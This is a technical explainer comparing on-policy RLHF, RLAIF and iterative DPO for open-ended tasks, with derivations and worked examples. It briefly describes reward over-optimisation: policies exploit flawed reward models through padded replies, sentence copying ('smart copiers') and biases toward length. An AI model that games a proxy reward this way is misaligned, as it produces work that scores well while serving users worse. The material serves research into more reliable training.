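# On-policy RLHF, RLAIF and iterative DPO compared, for tasks without an automatic check

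## The problem of training without an automatic check

Developers usually train a language model in stages. The model first learns to predict the next word in a large body of text, then to imitate examples of good answers. Later, developers adjust it according to how good its responses are, which requires a reward, meaning a score or at least a verdict on each response. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) takes the reward from people's judgements, while reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) takes it from another language model's judgements. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on judgements of paired responses without first using them to build a separate scoring model, and iterative DPO does this in rounds, with new responses each time. These methods exist because no program can work out the reward for much of what people want from a language model.

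### What a program can check

A program can score a model's answer to 17 times 24 as right or wrong by comparing it with 408. It has no correct answer to compare with when a user writes that her father died last week and that she cannot bring herself to open his letters. The model could offer condolences and ask what he was like, or it could explain that such feelings are normal and list five steps for settling an estate. Most people would probably prefer the condolences, though someone facing a legal deadline might not. A program could check that the reply contains the word "sorry" and stays under a hundred words, but a cold, useless reply could pass both checks.

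The reward for the reply to the grieving user is unverifiable, meaning no program can check whether a response is right, so a person or a model must judge it. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, call such tasks "fuzzy" and include diplomacy and moral philosophy among them. These tasks are difficult partly because they have many good answers. *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (2026) also points out that an answer can succeed in one respect and fail in another. A single pass-or-fail grade doesn't distinguish a reply that misses the request from one that meets it clumsily.

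A program can sometimes check only part of a task. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook, contrasts asking which of two chatbots wrote the better poem about an optimistic goldfish with asking who is president of the United States. Elsewhere, the book adds the condition that every sentence of the goldfish poem start with the letter g. A program can check that condition but not how good the poem is.

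*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical handbook, advises making a task verifiable if possible, because a program returns the same score every time and is almost free to run, while a learned reward is an approximation with flaws that training can exploit. But results in *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) on AlpacaEval 2, a test of answers to everyday requests, suggest that training on checkable tasks alone does not improve quality on other tasks. Models trained with a verifier, which checks answers for correctness, scored 29.9 per cent after training on mathematics problems and 35.1 per cent after training on web questions. General-Reasoner-4B, trained on 46 times as many web questions, did no better, at 30.3 per cent.

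Open-ended quality rose only when a reward model, which scores responses based on human preferences, replaced the verifier, and it rose more as the share of open-ended prompts grew. The swap changed little on mathematics prompts. AlpacaEval 2 relies on an AI judge, which may favour some of the same surface features as the reward model, so the size of the gain is uncertain. Still, it seems safe to conclude that training with a correctness check does not teach a model to do open-ended tasks well, such as writing a letter of condolence.

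### From comparisons to a score

In early trials, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) found that people struggled to give responses consistent, fine-grained scores, and that comparisons were almost as useful as scores (*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*). Comparing two responses is also often much easier than writing an ideal one, which Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) give as a main reason for RLHF in their survey for statisticians, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The training data therefore usually consists of preference pairs, each made up of two responses to one prompt and a label marking the better one.

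To get from labels to scores, most methods rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. It assumes that every response a has a hidden score r(a), and that a judge chooses a over b with probability

P(a beats b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The sigmoid function, σ, turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Two responses with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred. A response that leads by one point has a 73 per cent chance of being preferred, and one that leads by two points has an 88 per cent chance. Only the difference enters the formula, so adding ten points to every response's score would not change the predicted choices. Preference pairs therefore cannot establish an absolute level of quality, as Liu and colleagues note. If the condolences score 3, that number is meaningful only in comparison with the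 score of another reply to the same message.

A reward model is a network that computes r. Developers typically take a pretrained language model, replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number, and adjust the network to maximise the probability that the formula gives to people's labels. The reward model can then score any response without a human rater. Its score is called a proxy reward because training maximises it in place of the quality that people want.

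The Bradley-Terry model makes the strong assumption that one number per response is enough. Suppose 70 people in 100 choose the condolences over the list of steps. The model fits this with a lead of about 0.85 points. It would fit the same lead if each of the 100 people chose the condolences seven times in ten. The score therefore can't distinguish a mild preference that everyone shares from a firm split between mourners who want company and mourners who want help with the paperwork. Lambert raises a related worry that low agreement in the labels may mask differences in context between users, which training then averages over.

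This much disagreement is normal. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) puts typical agreement between people at only around 70 per cent. When Ziegler and colleagues picked the best of four responses, they agreed with one another about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. They agreed with their hired labellers 46 per cent of the time on summaries and 38 per cent on the sentiment of a passage. The labels are therefore informative but very noisy.

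Noise averages out as labels accumulate, but systematic error does not. The lack of a right answer does the most harm when the error is systematic. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists biases toward long responses, toward responses in a certain position, and, for AI judges, toward their own output. It observes that such biases are harder to detect without ground truth to calibrate against.

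Because the proxy can be wrong, developers usually do not let training chase it without limit. They penalise the policy, which is the language model under training seen as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt, for moving away from a reference model, usually a frozen copy of the starting point. The measure of how far it has moved is the KL divergence (Kullback-Leibler divergence). For one prompt it is

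KL(policy ‖ reference) = the average of log[policy(y) / reference(y)] over responses y drawn from the policy.

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical. If only two replies to the grieving user were possible and the reference model gave each half the time, a policy that offered condolences 90% of the time would have a KL divergence of 0.37, using natural logarithms. If the reference model had offered condolences only 1% of the time, the same policy would have a divergence of 3.8. The penalty is thus heaviest where the policy often gives responses that the reference model rarely gave.

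Ziegler and colleagues used a KL penalty to keep some variety in the responses and to keep the policy within the range where the reward model is valid. In their experiments on style, the penalty also kept the text coherent and on topic, which their labellers had not been asked to judge. The penalty limits how far an error in the reward can shift the policy, but it does not correct the error.

### Three questions behind three names

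The names on-policy RLHF, RLAIF and iterative DPO each describe a different feature of a training run. "RLAIF" identifies the judge, "on-policy" describes where the responses come from, and "DPO" is a loss, the quantity that training minimizes. Every run needs a judge, a source of responses and a loss, and choosing one leaves the other two largely open.

Tasks without an automatic check need either human judges or an AI judge, which is a language model prompted to compare or score responses. Lambert estimates that in 2026 one human comparison costs about a dollar or more and one AI comparison costs less than a cent. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy with little bias, while AI labels are biased with little noise.

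Strictly, training is on-policy when it uses responses that the current policy has just produced, and offline when it uses a fixed set collected beforehand. Lambert warns that, with preference data, people often use "on-policy" more loosely for responses from the same family of models. Two papers that both claim on-policy data may therefore have done quite different things. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, define the term by the source of the responses and treat the kind of supervision separately. *SAIL* (2024) likewise distinguishes the sources of the prompts, the responses and the preferences in training data.

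The methods differ in their loss. Reinforcement learning trains the policy to maximise a reward, while DPO trains it on pairs of responses, raising the probability of the better response relative to the worse one. DPO needs no separate reward model, but it still uses a reference model and relies on the Bradley-Terry assumption about preferences.

The table sets out the usual forms. It divides recency into two columns, because labels have an age as well as responses.

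| Method | Who judges | Age of the responses | Age of the labels | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | People or an AI | Collected before training, often from other models | Collected before training | Pairs to tell apart |
| Iterative DPO | People or an AI, sometimes through a reward model | New each round, from the latest policy | New each round, or old if an earlier reward model picks the winners | Pairs to tell apart |
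| On-policy RLHF, frozen reward model | People, through the reward model | New at every step | Collected before training | Score to maximise |
| On-policy RLHF, retrained reward model | People, through the reward model | New at every step | Renewed at intervals | Score to maximise |
| RLAIF | An AI, directly or through a reward model | Usually new at every step | New at every step if the judge scores directly, otherwise old or renewed at intervals | Usually a score to maximise |

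Many real systems fit more than one of these categories. In *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, Guo et al. (2024) had an AI judge label fresh responses and trained on the resulting pairs with DPO-type losses. The method counts as RLAIF because the judge is an AI, and as online DPO because of its loss. Human evaluators preferred its results to those of both offline training and RLHF. But it differs from standard RLHF in the judge, the age of the labels and the loss, so the comparison doesn't show which change caused the improvement.

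RLAIF and DPO can be used together, because RLAIF refers to the source of the feedback and DPO to the training method. *RLHF Workflow* (2024) treats iterative DPO as a form of online RLHF. *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges* (2025) describes a run without a reward model. The target language had no preference dataset to train one on, so an AI judge scored each new response directly.

### Fresh responses without fresh labels

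On-policy RLHF with a frozen reward model generates new responses at every step but collects no new labels. The reward model learned from human comparisons of the starting model's responses, perhaps made months earlier, and has to score responses that nobody has judged. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, attribute the reward model's declining accuracy to the policy's responses becoming less like those in the preference pairs as training proceeds. New human comparisons of current responses would address this, but they are slow and expensive. The paper proposes retraining the reward model on the old pairs, with more weight on those that the current policy would be likely to produce, which requires no new labels.

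An early experiment by Ziegler and colleagues comes close to isolating the effect of fresh labels. They trained a version of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, by on-policy reinforcement learning in two ways. In one, the reward model learned only from comparisons of the original model's responses. In the other, labellers kept comparing responses from the changing policy, and the researchers retrained the reward model 19 times during training. When the task was to summarise Reddit posts, labellers preferred the policy trained with fresh labels 71 per cent of the time, and the policy trained with old labels often gave inaccurate summaries. Fresh labels made no visible difference when the task was to continue a passage in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style, where the votes split 50 to 50 and 52 to 48. The researchers suggest that the style tasks needed very little data. Fresh labels seem to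 matter more where quality is harder to learn, but two kinds of task with one small model are weak evidence for a general rule.

The same experiment had another problem, which fresh labels cannot fix. The summarising models became what the researchers call "smart copiers", lifting whole sentences from the source. The instructions penalised inaccuracy but not copying, and some labellers may have used copying as a quick sign that a summary was accurate. New labels update the reward model to match what labellers choose, including any shortcuts they take.

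Retraining on new labels has since become a recognised variant, which *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) calls iterated or online RLHF and describes as effective but "naturally expensive and time-consuming". *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), from the AI company Anthropic, gives a reason to expect retraining to help. A partly trained policy produces mostly good responses, so comparing them teaches the reward model to separate the good from the very good, a distinction the first labels rarely covered. Training also tends to make a policy's responses more alike, which the paper warns could make the new data less varied.

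How often to collect new labels depends on the budget. Ye and Benton train the policy against a proxy until over-optimisation sets in, which means the proxy reward still rises while true quality falls. Only then do they collect new expert judgements and update the proxy. A strong AI model stood in for the human expert. For a small model writing short stories, a version of this scheme that updated the proxy at fixed intervals achieved around 80 per cent of the improvement from having the expert score every response, with as little as a twentieth of the expert judgements.

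An AI judge costs less than a cent per comparison, so it can label every response as the model generates it. Fresh labels are therefore common in RLAIF and rare in RLHF, which makes it easy to confuse the effect of a different judge with the effect of newer labels.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Mathematical results show what must happen under stated assumptions. For example, Ackermann and colleagues show that RLHF with a frozen reward model may miss the best policy, even with unlimited data, if no setting of the reward model matches human judgement exactly. Such a result shows that a problem is possible in principle, but not how large it is in a real model.

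Simulated-labeller experiments measure the size of this problem. A large "gold" reward model replaces the human judge, so researchers can track true quality, as the simulation defines it, at every step and repeat the run as often as they like. But the gold model is itself a network, and its mistakes may not resemble people's.

Full training runs on open-ended tasks use real requests and often human judges, but they seldom vary one thing at a time. In 2022, crowdworkers clearly preferred Anthropic's model trained with fresh labels, but *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* states that this model also had about 20 per cent more data and better training settings.

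Comparing human and AI labels isolates the effect of the judge, and can show where the two agree and what each tends to get wrong. Agreement on a fixed set of pairs is weaker evidence about training, because training pushes the policy towards whatever the judge it is trained on overrates.

Developers' reports on deployed models show which methods work at full scale, with millions of users. The reports seldom show that another method would have done worse, because developers rarely publish the training runs they decided against.

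## How each method updates the model

On-policy RLHF, RLAIF and DPO usually pursue the same goal: a policy whose responses score well on average and that stays close to the reference model. For a prompt x and a response y, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the goal as

maximise: average of r(x, y) − β · KL(policy ‖ reference).

The average is over prompts and the policy's own responses to them. The number β sets the penalty for moving away from the policy's starting point, the reference model. A smaller β lets the policy move further from it to increase the score. On-policy RLHF and most RLAIF optimize this objective in many small steps, by generating responses and scoring them. DPO rearranges the objective algebraically into a loss on preference pairs.

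### On-policy RLHF: sample, score, update

A language model writes by drawing one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. The draws are random choices among separate tokens, so the usual calculus of neural-network training cannot pass from the score back through the text to the model's parameters. Policy-gradient methods get round this by trying responses out. Each sampled response changes the parameters in proportion to

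A(x, y) · ∇ log π(y | x).

Here π(y | x) is the policy's probability of giving response y for prompt x, and ∇ log π(y | x) is the change in the parameters that makes y more likely. The advantage, A, measures how much better y scored than the policy's responses to that prompt usually do. The update makes y more likely if A is positive and less likely if it is negative.

In one step of on-policy RLHF, the policy answers a batch of prompts and the reward model scores each answer. The algorithm converts the scores into advantages and uses them to update the policy. The next step starts with new answers from the updated policy.

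Training could use raw scores instead of advantages, but the updates would be noisier. Suppose every reply to the user who cannot open her late father's letters scores between 6 and 9. Training on raw scores would make every sampled reply more likely, including the worst. Subtracting a baseline, such as the expected score for that prompt, removes much of the noise without changing the average direction of the update. It also removes the arbitrary constant in Bradley-Terry scores.

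#### PPO

Most early RLHF systems used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues designed for simulated robots and video games (*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, 2017). PPO gets its baseline from a value model, a second network that learns during training to predict the eventual reward from the prompt and the text so far. A token's advantage is roughly how much the eventual reward exceeds the value model's prediction at that point. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on a mathematical language model, points out that the reward model usually scores only the finished response, which makes it hard for the value model to learn accurate predictions for every token.

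PPO makes several passes over each batch of responses, which saves on sampling. By the second pass, however, the responses come from a slightly older policy. PPO therefore tracks the ratio ρ between a token's probability under the current policy and its probability when the policy wrote it, and maximises

the smaller of ρ · A and clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A,

where "clip" holds ρ within the stated range and ε is typically 0.2. If a token has a positive advantage, raising its probability by up to 20 per cent improves the objective. Raising it further gains nothing, so the push stops. For a token with a negative advantage, the push stops once its probability has fallen by 20 per cent. If an update has moved a token in the wrong direction, the clip does not apply and later passes can correct the mistake.

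Schulman and colleagues tested the clip on seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. PPO averaged 0.82 with the clip at ε = 0.2, 0.74 with the best KL penalty in place of the clip, and −0.39 with neither. The networks were small and controlled robots, so these scores don't carry over to language models, but they show how badly repeated passes over one batch can go without some limit.

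The clip limits how far the policy moves from the version that generated the current batch, but the policy can still drift a long way over thousands of batches. RLHF limits this drift with a KL penalty against the reference model. The standard approach subtracts β · log(π / π_ref) from the reward at every token, where π and π_ref are the token's probabilities under the policy and the reference model. If a token is twice as likely under the policy as under the reference model, the penalty lowers the reward by 0.69β.

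PPO takes a lot of memory. According to *RLHF Workflow*, it has to load four large models at once: the policy, the value model, the reward model and the reference model.

#### GRPO

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced, does without the value model. The policy writes a group of responses to the same prompt, and the group's own average score becomes the baseline:

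A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage. Lambert observes that GRPO often needs far more samples per prompt than PPO, because a response's advantage depends entirely on how it compares with the others in its group. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 responses per question.

Dividing by the standard deviation matters more when the reward is unverifiable, because small differences in a learned reward may be mostly noise. If four replies score within a tenth of a point of one another, the division makes those differences count as much as differences of several points. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) defines the advantage as the score minus the group's mean, without this division. It also leaves out the original method's division by response length, because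 that can bias training.

GRPO puts the KL penalty in the loss, whereas PPO usually subtracts it from the reward. In the gradient that *DeepSeekMath* derives, the penalty adds β(π_ref / π − 1) to each token's advantage. With the paper's β of 0.04, a token that has become ten times as likely as it was under the reference model loses 0.036 from its advantage, and no token can lose more than 0.04. Advantages are typically around 1 in size, so the penalty does little to restrain a response that the reward model keeps overrating. The penalty that PPO subtracts from the reward has no such limit and keeps growing with the ratio π / π_ref.

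*DeepSeekMath* also describes an iterative version that periodically retrains the reward model on the policy's recent responses, mixed with 10 per cent of older data, and makes the current policy the new reference model.

### RLAIF: from a prompt to a reward

RLAIF can use either of these algorithms, or a simpler one, once an AI judge's verdicts have become a reward. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, describe that step in detail for summaries and for helpful and harmless dialogue. Their judge is an ordinary language model with no special training for judging. (Constitutional AI, Anthropic's earlier form of RLAIF, trained its reward model on a mixture of human and AI labels.)

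The prompt to the judge begins with a task description, which can be a bare request to say which response is better or detailed instructions like those that human raters get. A few worked examples may follow. The prompt then gives the text, the two candidate responses and an ending such as "Preferred Response=". The researchers use the probabilities that the judge assigns to "1" and "2" as the next token, rather than a written verdict, and rescale them to add up to one. The result is a soft label, such as 0.6 for the first response and 0.4 for the second, which records the strength of the preference.

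Judges often favour a response because of its position in the prompt, and Lee and colleagues found this especially common in smaller models. They therefore query the judge twice, once in each order, and average the scores. If the judge gives the condolences 0.8 when they come first and 0.4 when they come second, the label is 0.6. Averaging over both orders cancels a bias towards the first position but not one towards long replies, because the longer reply is longer in both orders.

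The judge can also reason before choosing. The researchers first prompt it to explain which response is better, covering points such as coherence and accuracy. They then add the explanation to the original prompt and read off the probabilities of "1" and "2" as before.

Lee and colleagues compare two ways of using the judge to train the policy. The usual one trains a reward model on the judge's labels and then runs reinforcement learning against that reward model, as in RLHF. A soft label carries more information than a bare verdict, which records only which response won. For example, a label of 0.6 trains the reward model to score the favored response about 0.4 points higher than the other. But the reward model imitates the judge, so it can add its own errors to the judge's. It also goes stale, as a reward model trained on human labels does.

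The direct route replaces the reward model with the judge's own ratings. The judge rates each new response from 1 to 10, and the researchers average the ten possible ratings, weighted by the probability that the judge gives to each. If the judge gives 7 a probability of 60 per cent and 8 a probability of 40 per cent, the rating is 7.4. The researchers then rescale the rating to lie between −1 and 1 (about 0.42 in this example, if the rescaling is linear) and use it as the reward. This avoids having a reward model that becomes outdated as the policy changes, but the judge may still misjudge the odd responses that a heavily trained policy produces, and every response requires a call to the judge. The judge also has to rate a single response, which people found harder than comparing two.

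A judge's verdict can also go straight into a DPO loss. Guo and colleagues do this in their online method, which the survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes with two responses per prompt. *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025) argues that either-or verdicts limit what AI judges can contribute, and that nobody had properly adapted DPO-type losses to online training. It proposes training on the judge's scores instead.

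### DPO: the same goal without a reward model

DPO starts from the fact that the shared goal has an exact solution. For a single prompt, the quantity to maximise is the average, over the policy's responses, of r(y) − β log[π(y) / π_ref(y)]. Now define a new distribution,

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the sum of π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) over all possible responses, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Substituting this definition turns the quantity to maximise into

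β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term does not depend on the policy. The second is zero when the policy equals π* and negative otherwise, so π* is the best policy.

The best policy multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by exp(r/β). Suppose the reference model is equally likely to offer condolences or a list of steps, and the condolences score one point higher. With β at 1, the best policy offers condolences 73 per cent of the time. With β at 0.1, the odds in favour of condolences are about 22,000 to 1. Lowering β also magnifies errors in the reward. With β at 0.1, overrating a response by half a point multiplies its odds by nearly 150.

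Nobody can compute π* directly for a language model, because Z is a sum over every possible response. Rafailov and colleagues solve the equation for the reward instead. Taking logarithms gives

r(y) = β log[π*(y) / π_ref(y)] + β log Z.

The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards. Since Z is the same for every response to a given prompt, it drops out of the difference. If y_w is the preferred response and y_l the other one, then

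P(y_w beats y_l) = σ(β log[π*(y_w) / π_ref(y_w)] − β log[π*(y_l) / π_ref(y_l)]).

The reward has disappeared, and only two language models are left in the formula. The last step replaces the unknown π* with the policy under training, π, and adjusts π to make the labels in the dataset as probable as possible. The loss for one pair is

L = −log σ(β log[π(y_w) / π_ref(y_w)] − β log[π(y_l) / π_ref(y_l)]).

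Training on this loss needs neither sampling nor a value model. Liu and colleagues describe it as ordinary maximum-likelihood estimation under the Bradley-Terry model, with ratios of policy probabilities in place of a reward model.

#### The implicit reward

DPO's implicit reward is β log[π(y) / π_ref(y)], which is high when training has made a response much more likely than it was under the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, this form can express every reward that fits the Bradley-Terry model, apart from a constant for each prompt that doesn't affect the best policy. With perfect optimisation, DPO and reinforcement learning against a reward model would therefore reach the same policy.

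DPO still learns a reward implicitly, from the same labels that would be used to train a separate reward model. If labellers favour long replies, the implicit reward will be higher for long replies too. But developers have no separate reward model to test, retrain or apply to new responses.

The gradient of the loss shows how individual labels act on the policy. For each pair, the update raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the other, with a weight of

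β · σ(implicit reward of y_l − implicit reward of y_w).

At the start of training both implicit rewards are zero, so every pair has a weight of β/2. The weight shrinks once the policy ranks the pair as labelled, and rises towards β when the policy ranks it the other way. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make the model degenerate. When labels are unreliable, though, the weighting can emphasise the errors. If the policy has learned from most of the data that warm replies beat cold ones, a pair mislabelled in favour of the cold reply will keep one of the largest weights in the dataset.

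### DPO in rounds

The original recipe for DPO samples pairs of responses from the reference model, has people label them, and trains on that fixed set. When the pairs come from some other model, Rafailov and colleagues first train the reference model to imitate the preferred responses, so that it starts closer to the data. Iterative DPO keeps the loss and renews the data:

1. The current policy writes several responses to each of a batch of prompts.
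2. A person, a reward model or an AI judge compares or scores them.
3. The developers make one or more preference pairs from the result.
4. The policy trains on the pairs with the DPO loss for a number of update steps.
5. The updated policy replaces the one that writes the responses, and the loop begins again.

Lanchantin and colleagues describe the schedules with one number, s, which is the number of update steps between replacements of the model that writes the responses. An infinite s gives offline DPO, because the original model writes all the responses. Training is fully online when s is 1 and semi-online at values such as 5 or 10. They trained models at several of these settings and found a large gap between offline training and the rest. A larger s makes it easier for many machines to generate responses in parallel, because they don't have to wait for each update.

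For open-ended requests, their step 2 uses a reward model, and step 3 pairs the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one. For step 2, *RLHF Workflow* uses either an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model or a preference model. The preference model reads two responses together, as an AI judge does, but is trained on preference data to give the probability that the first is better. With the same base model and data, the two were about equally accurate on a test set of chat comparisons, but the preference model was more accurate on reasoning (94.7 per cent against 86.4). *RLHF Workflow* also adds each round's new pairs to those from earlier rounds, so later rounds train on both old and new pairs.

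#### Fixing or updating the reference model

The reference model in the loss can stay fixed throughout the loop or be updated to follow the policy. *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (2024) tests two ways of updating it. A soft update blends a little of the current policy into the reference model at every step. A hard update replaces the reference model with the current policy after a set number of steps.

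Updating the reference model lets the policy move further from the original model, and the formula for π* shows how much further. Suppose that each round reaches the exact optimum for the same reward, and that the resulting policy becomes the next reference model. Each round then multiplies the probabilities by another factor of exp(r/β), so ten rounds with β at 0.1 produce the same policy as a single run against the original reference model with β at 0.01. Real rounds stop far short of the exact optimum, but the effect is in the same direction. Each round also compounds any consistent error in the reward.

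Keeping the reference model fixed also carries risks. In the mathematics runs of Lanchantin and colleagues, online DPO with a fixed reference model was prone to collapse into very short responses that were less often correct, and updating the reference model helped prevent this. They kept it fixed in their open-ended runs, with β at 0.01. Some variants of DPO remove the reference model altogether, but *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) cites evidence that a policy trained without one can degenerate by assigning extreme probabilities. For unverifiable rewards, a fixed reference model seems the more cautious choice, since it is the only part of the loop that errors in the scorer cannot change.

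### One prompt and four responses

Suppose the policy writes four replies to the grieving user. The first offers condolences and asks about her father, the second is kind but brief, the third is long and padded, and the fourth misses the point. An accurate scorer gives them 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and −1.5. The table shows their advantages when the baseline is the group's mean score, as in Lanchantin and colleagues' version of GRPO. It also shows the advantages if the scorer overrates the third reply because of its length and gives it 3.0.

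| Reply | Accurate score | Advantage | Score with error | Advantage with error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 0.875 |
| Second | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | −0.125 |
| Third | 0.5 | 0 | 3.0 | 1.875 |
| Fourth | −1.5 | −2.0 | −1.5 | −2.625 |

With accurate scores, the mean is 0.5. GRPO makes the first reply much more likely, the second a little more likely, and the fourth much less likely. The third reply contributes no update. A PPO value model that predicted 0.5 for this prompt would lead to the same four numbers, one for each whole reply.

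DPO with best-against-worst pairing keeps only the first and fourth replies. Before training, the policy and the reference model are identical, so both log-ratios are zero and the loss is −log σ(0) ≈ 0.693. If training then brings the log-ratios to +1 and −2, the first reply becomes about 2.7 times as likely as under the reference model, and the fourth about a seventh as likely. With β at 0.1, the difference in implicit reward is 0.1 × (1 + 2) = 0.3, and the loss falls to −log σ(0.3) ≈ 0.554.

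DPO's loss depends only on the difference between the log-ratios of the good and bad replies. Log-ratios of −1 for the good reply and −4 for the bad one therefore give the same loss as any other pair that differs by 3, even though the good reply has become less likely than before. Lanchantin and colleagues looked for such a fall in their mathematics runs and found no substantial one.

The DPO loss also uses only the fact that the first reply won and ignores its 3.5-point lead. If the scores were true rewards, the best policy at this β would separate the two log-ratios by 35.

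#### How alike the two updates are

The GRPO update on these four replies is also a set of comparisons. For mean-centred advantages,

sum of A_i · ∇ log π(y_i) = ¼ · sum over the six pairs of (score gap) · [∇ log π(higher-scoring) − ∇ log π(lower-scoring)].

The expression in square brackets is also the contrast in the DPO gradient. GRPO applies it to all six pairs, weighting each in proportion to the gap between its scores, while DPO applies it to only one. In this example, DPO's pair accounts for about a third of GRPO's total weight. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) proves that, for right-or-wrong rewards and without the clip, the GRPO gradient is a positively weighted average of DPO-style contrasts.

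*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that GRPO with two responses per prompt did as well as GRPO with sixteen on most reasoning benchmarks, and attributes this to GRPO's implicit contrast between responses. With only two responses, dividing by the standard deviation makes the advantages +1 and −1 whatever the gap between the scores, so GRPO, like DPO, ignores the size of the scores. Lanchantin and colleagues trained DPO on every pairing of a right answer with a wrong one in mathematics and saw no substantial change. Both results come from tasks with an automatic check, where all right answers get the same reward. Graded scores for open-ended replies contain more information, which is lost when only a single pair is used.

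The two losses are still different. *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?* (Gaikwad, 2025) shows that standard GRPO cannot be rewritten as DPO, because GRPO's treatment of a pair depends on the other responses in the group. In the table, for example, the first and fourth replies each keep the same score in both cases. But the gap between their advantages shrinks from about 2.7 to 2.1 when the scorer overrates the third reply, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. In DPO, the loss for a given pair does not depend on other responses, although the choice of pair does.

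#### What the scoring error does

After the error, GRPO gives its largest upward push to the padded reply, which receives 68 per cent of the positive advantage. The best reply still gets an upward push, but a smaller one than before, and the second reply becomes slightly less likely. DPO pairs the padded reply, which is the third, with the fourth. The label on this pair is correct, because the padded reply is better than one that misses the point. But the update leaves out the two best replies, so the whole upward push goes to a mediocre one.

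The same error therefore enters both methods, and choosing the extremes concentrates it. Neither loss can identify 3.0 as a mistake. *DeepSeekMath* notes that current algorithms generally rely fully on the reward they receive, and that about 20 per cent of the labels are wrong even in PRM800K, a dataset of reasoning steps carefully labelled by trained annotators.

Concentrating the update on one pair can also help DPO. If the scorer had overrated the third reply at 1.9, just below the first reply's score, DPO would have kept its original pair and the error would have had no effect. GRPO's update would have included part of the error. At 2.1, DPO would have wrongly used the third reply as its preferred reply instead of the first. If the scorer had given the third reply 30, mean-centred GRPO would have pushed the best reply down hard, with an advantage of about −5.9, while DPO's update would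 have been the same as at 2.1. Which method is harmed more depends on how large the scorer's errors are and where in the ranking they fall.

One prompt cannot settle that, because it does not show how often a real scorer's mistakes reach the top of the ranking. Sampling more responses should make this more common, since the highest of many noisy scores is likely to be an overestimate. One prompt also does not show how much of the error remains after thousands of prompts, over which a steady preference for padding would add up. Finally, the example stops after one update. In both on-policy RLHF and iterative DPO, the same scorer then ranks new responses from a policy that the error has already shifted towards longer replies.

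## Mathematical results on fresh data

A model can learn to prefer a good reply only if its training data contain one. Suppose the grieving user could get one of two replies, condolences or a list of steps, and people prefer the condolences. If the starting model produces condolences once in a thousand tries, two replies drawn from it will differ in about one pair in 500. The other pairs compare a reply with itself, so their labels are useless. A thousand labels would therefore give about two useful comparisons. If the model produced condolences one time in ten, they would give about 180.

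Coverage measures how well the sampled data represent the responses the best policy would give. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the expected number of tries before a model produces a best response, averaged over prompts. In the example it is 1,000. Other papers divide each response's probability under some target policy by its probability under the starting model, and use the largest ratio. If the best policy offered condolences nine times in ten, that ratio would be 900. Under both definitions, a smaller number means better coverage.

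### Why offline DPO needs wider coverage

Although DPO and RLHF share a goal, *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) shows that they differ in how they handle responses missing from the labelled pairs. The paper proves that DPO on a fixed dataset needs global coverage, meaning that the ratio of a policy's probability for a response to the reference model's stays below some constant C for every possible policy. This includes a policy that always gives the same piece of gibberish, so the reference model would have to produce that gibberish with probability at least 1/C. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty needs only partial coverage, meaning that the ratio has to stay bounded only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model.

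Their counterexample has three responses. Let the third be a reply in the wrong language, which the reference model never gives and no labeller ever saw. Suppose DPO learns implicit rewards for the condolences and the list that are both too low by the same small amount, δ. This error doesn't affect the loss, which depends only on the difference between the two rewards. An implicit reward is β times the log of a probability ratio, so each reply's probability is exp(−δ/β) times what it should be. With β at 0.1 and δ at 0.01, each reply loses 9.5 per cent of its probability. With δ at 0.1, each loses 63 per cent. All the lost probability goes to the reply in the wrong language.

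The KL divergence is then infinite, because the reference model gave that reply a probability of zero. Real language models never give a reply a probability of exactly zero, so in practice the divergence is finite. The loss allows this outcome but does not force it. The same freedom lets DPO make a good reply less likely, as long as the bad reply's probability falls further.

On-policy RLHF closes this gap because the policy generates responses during training. If it starts to respond in the wrong language, the KL penalty applies to those responses. If the reward model's scores lie between −R′ and R′, the trained policy's KL divergence is at most 2R′/β. Song and colleagues need this limit because RLHF would also fail if the reward model could give the unseen reply an arbitrarily high score. Developers commonly clip or normalise rewards, so the assumption is reasonable.

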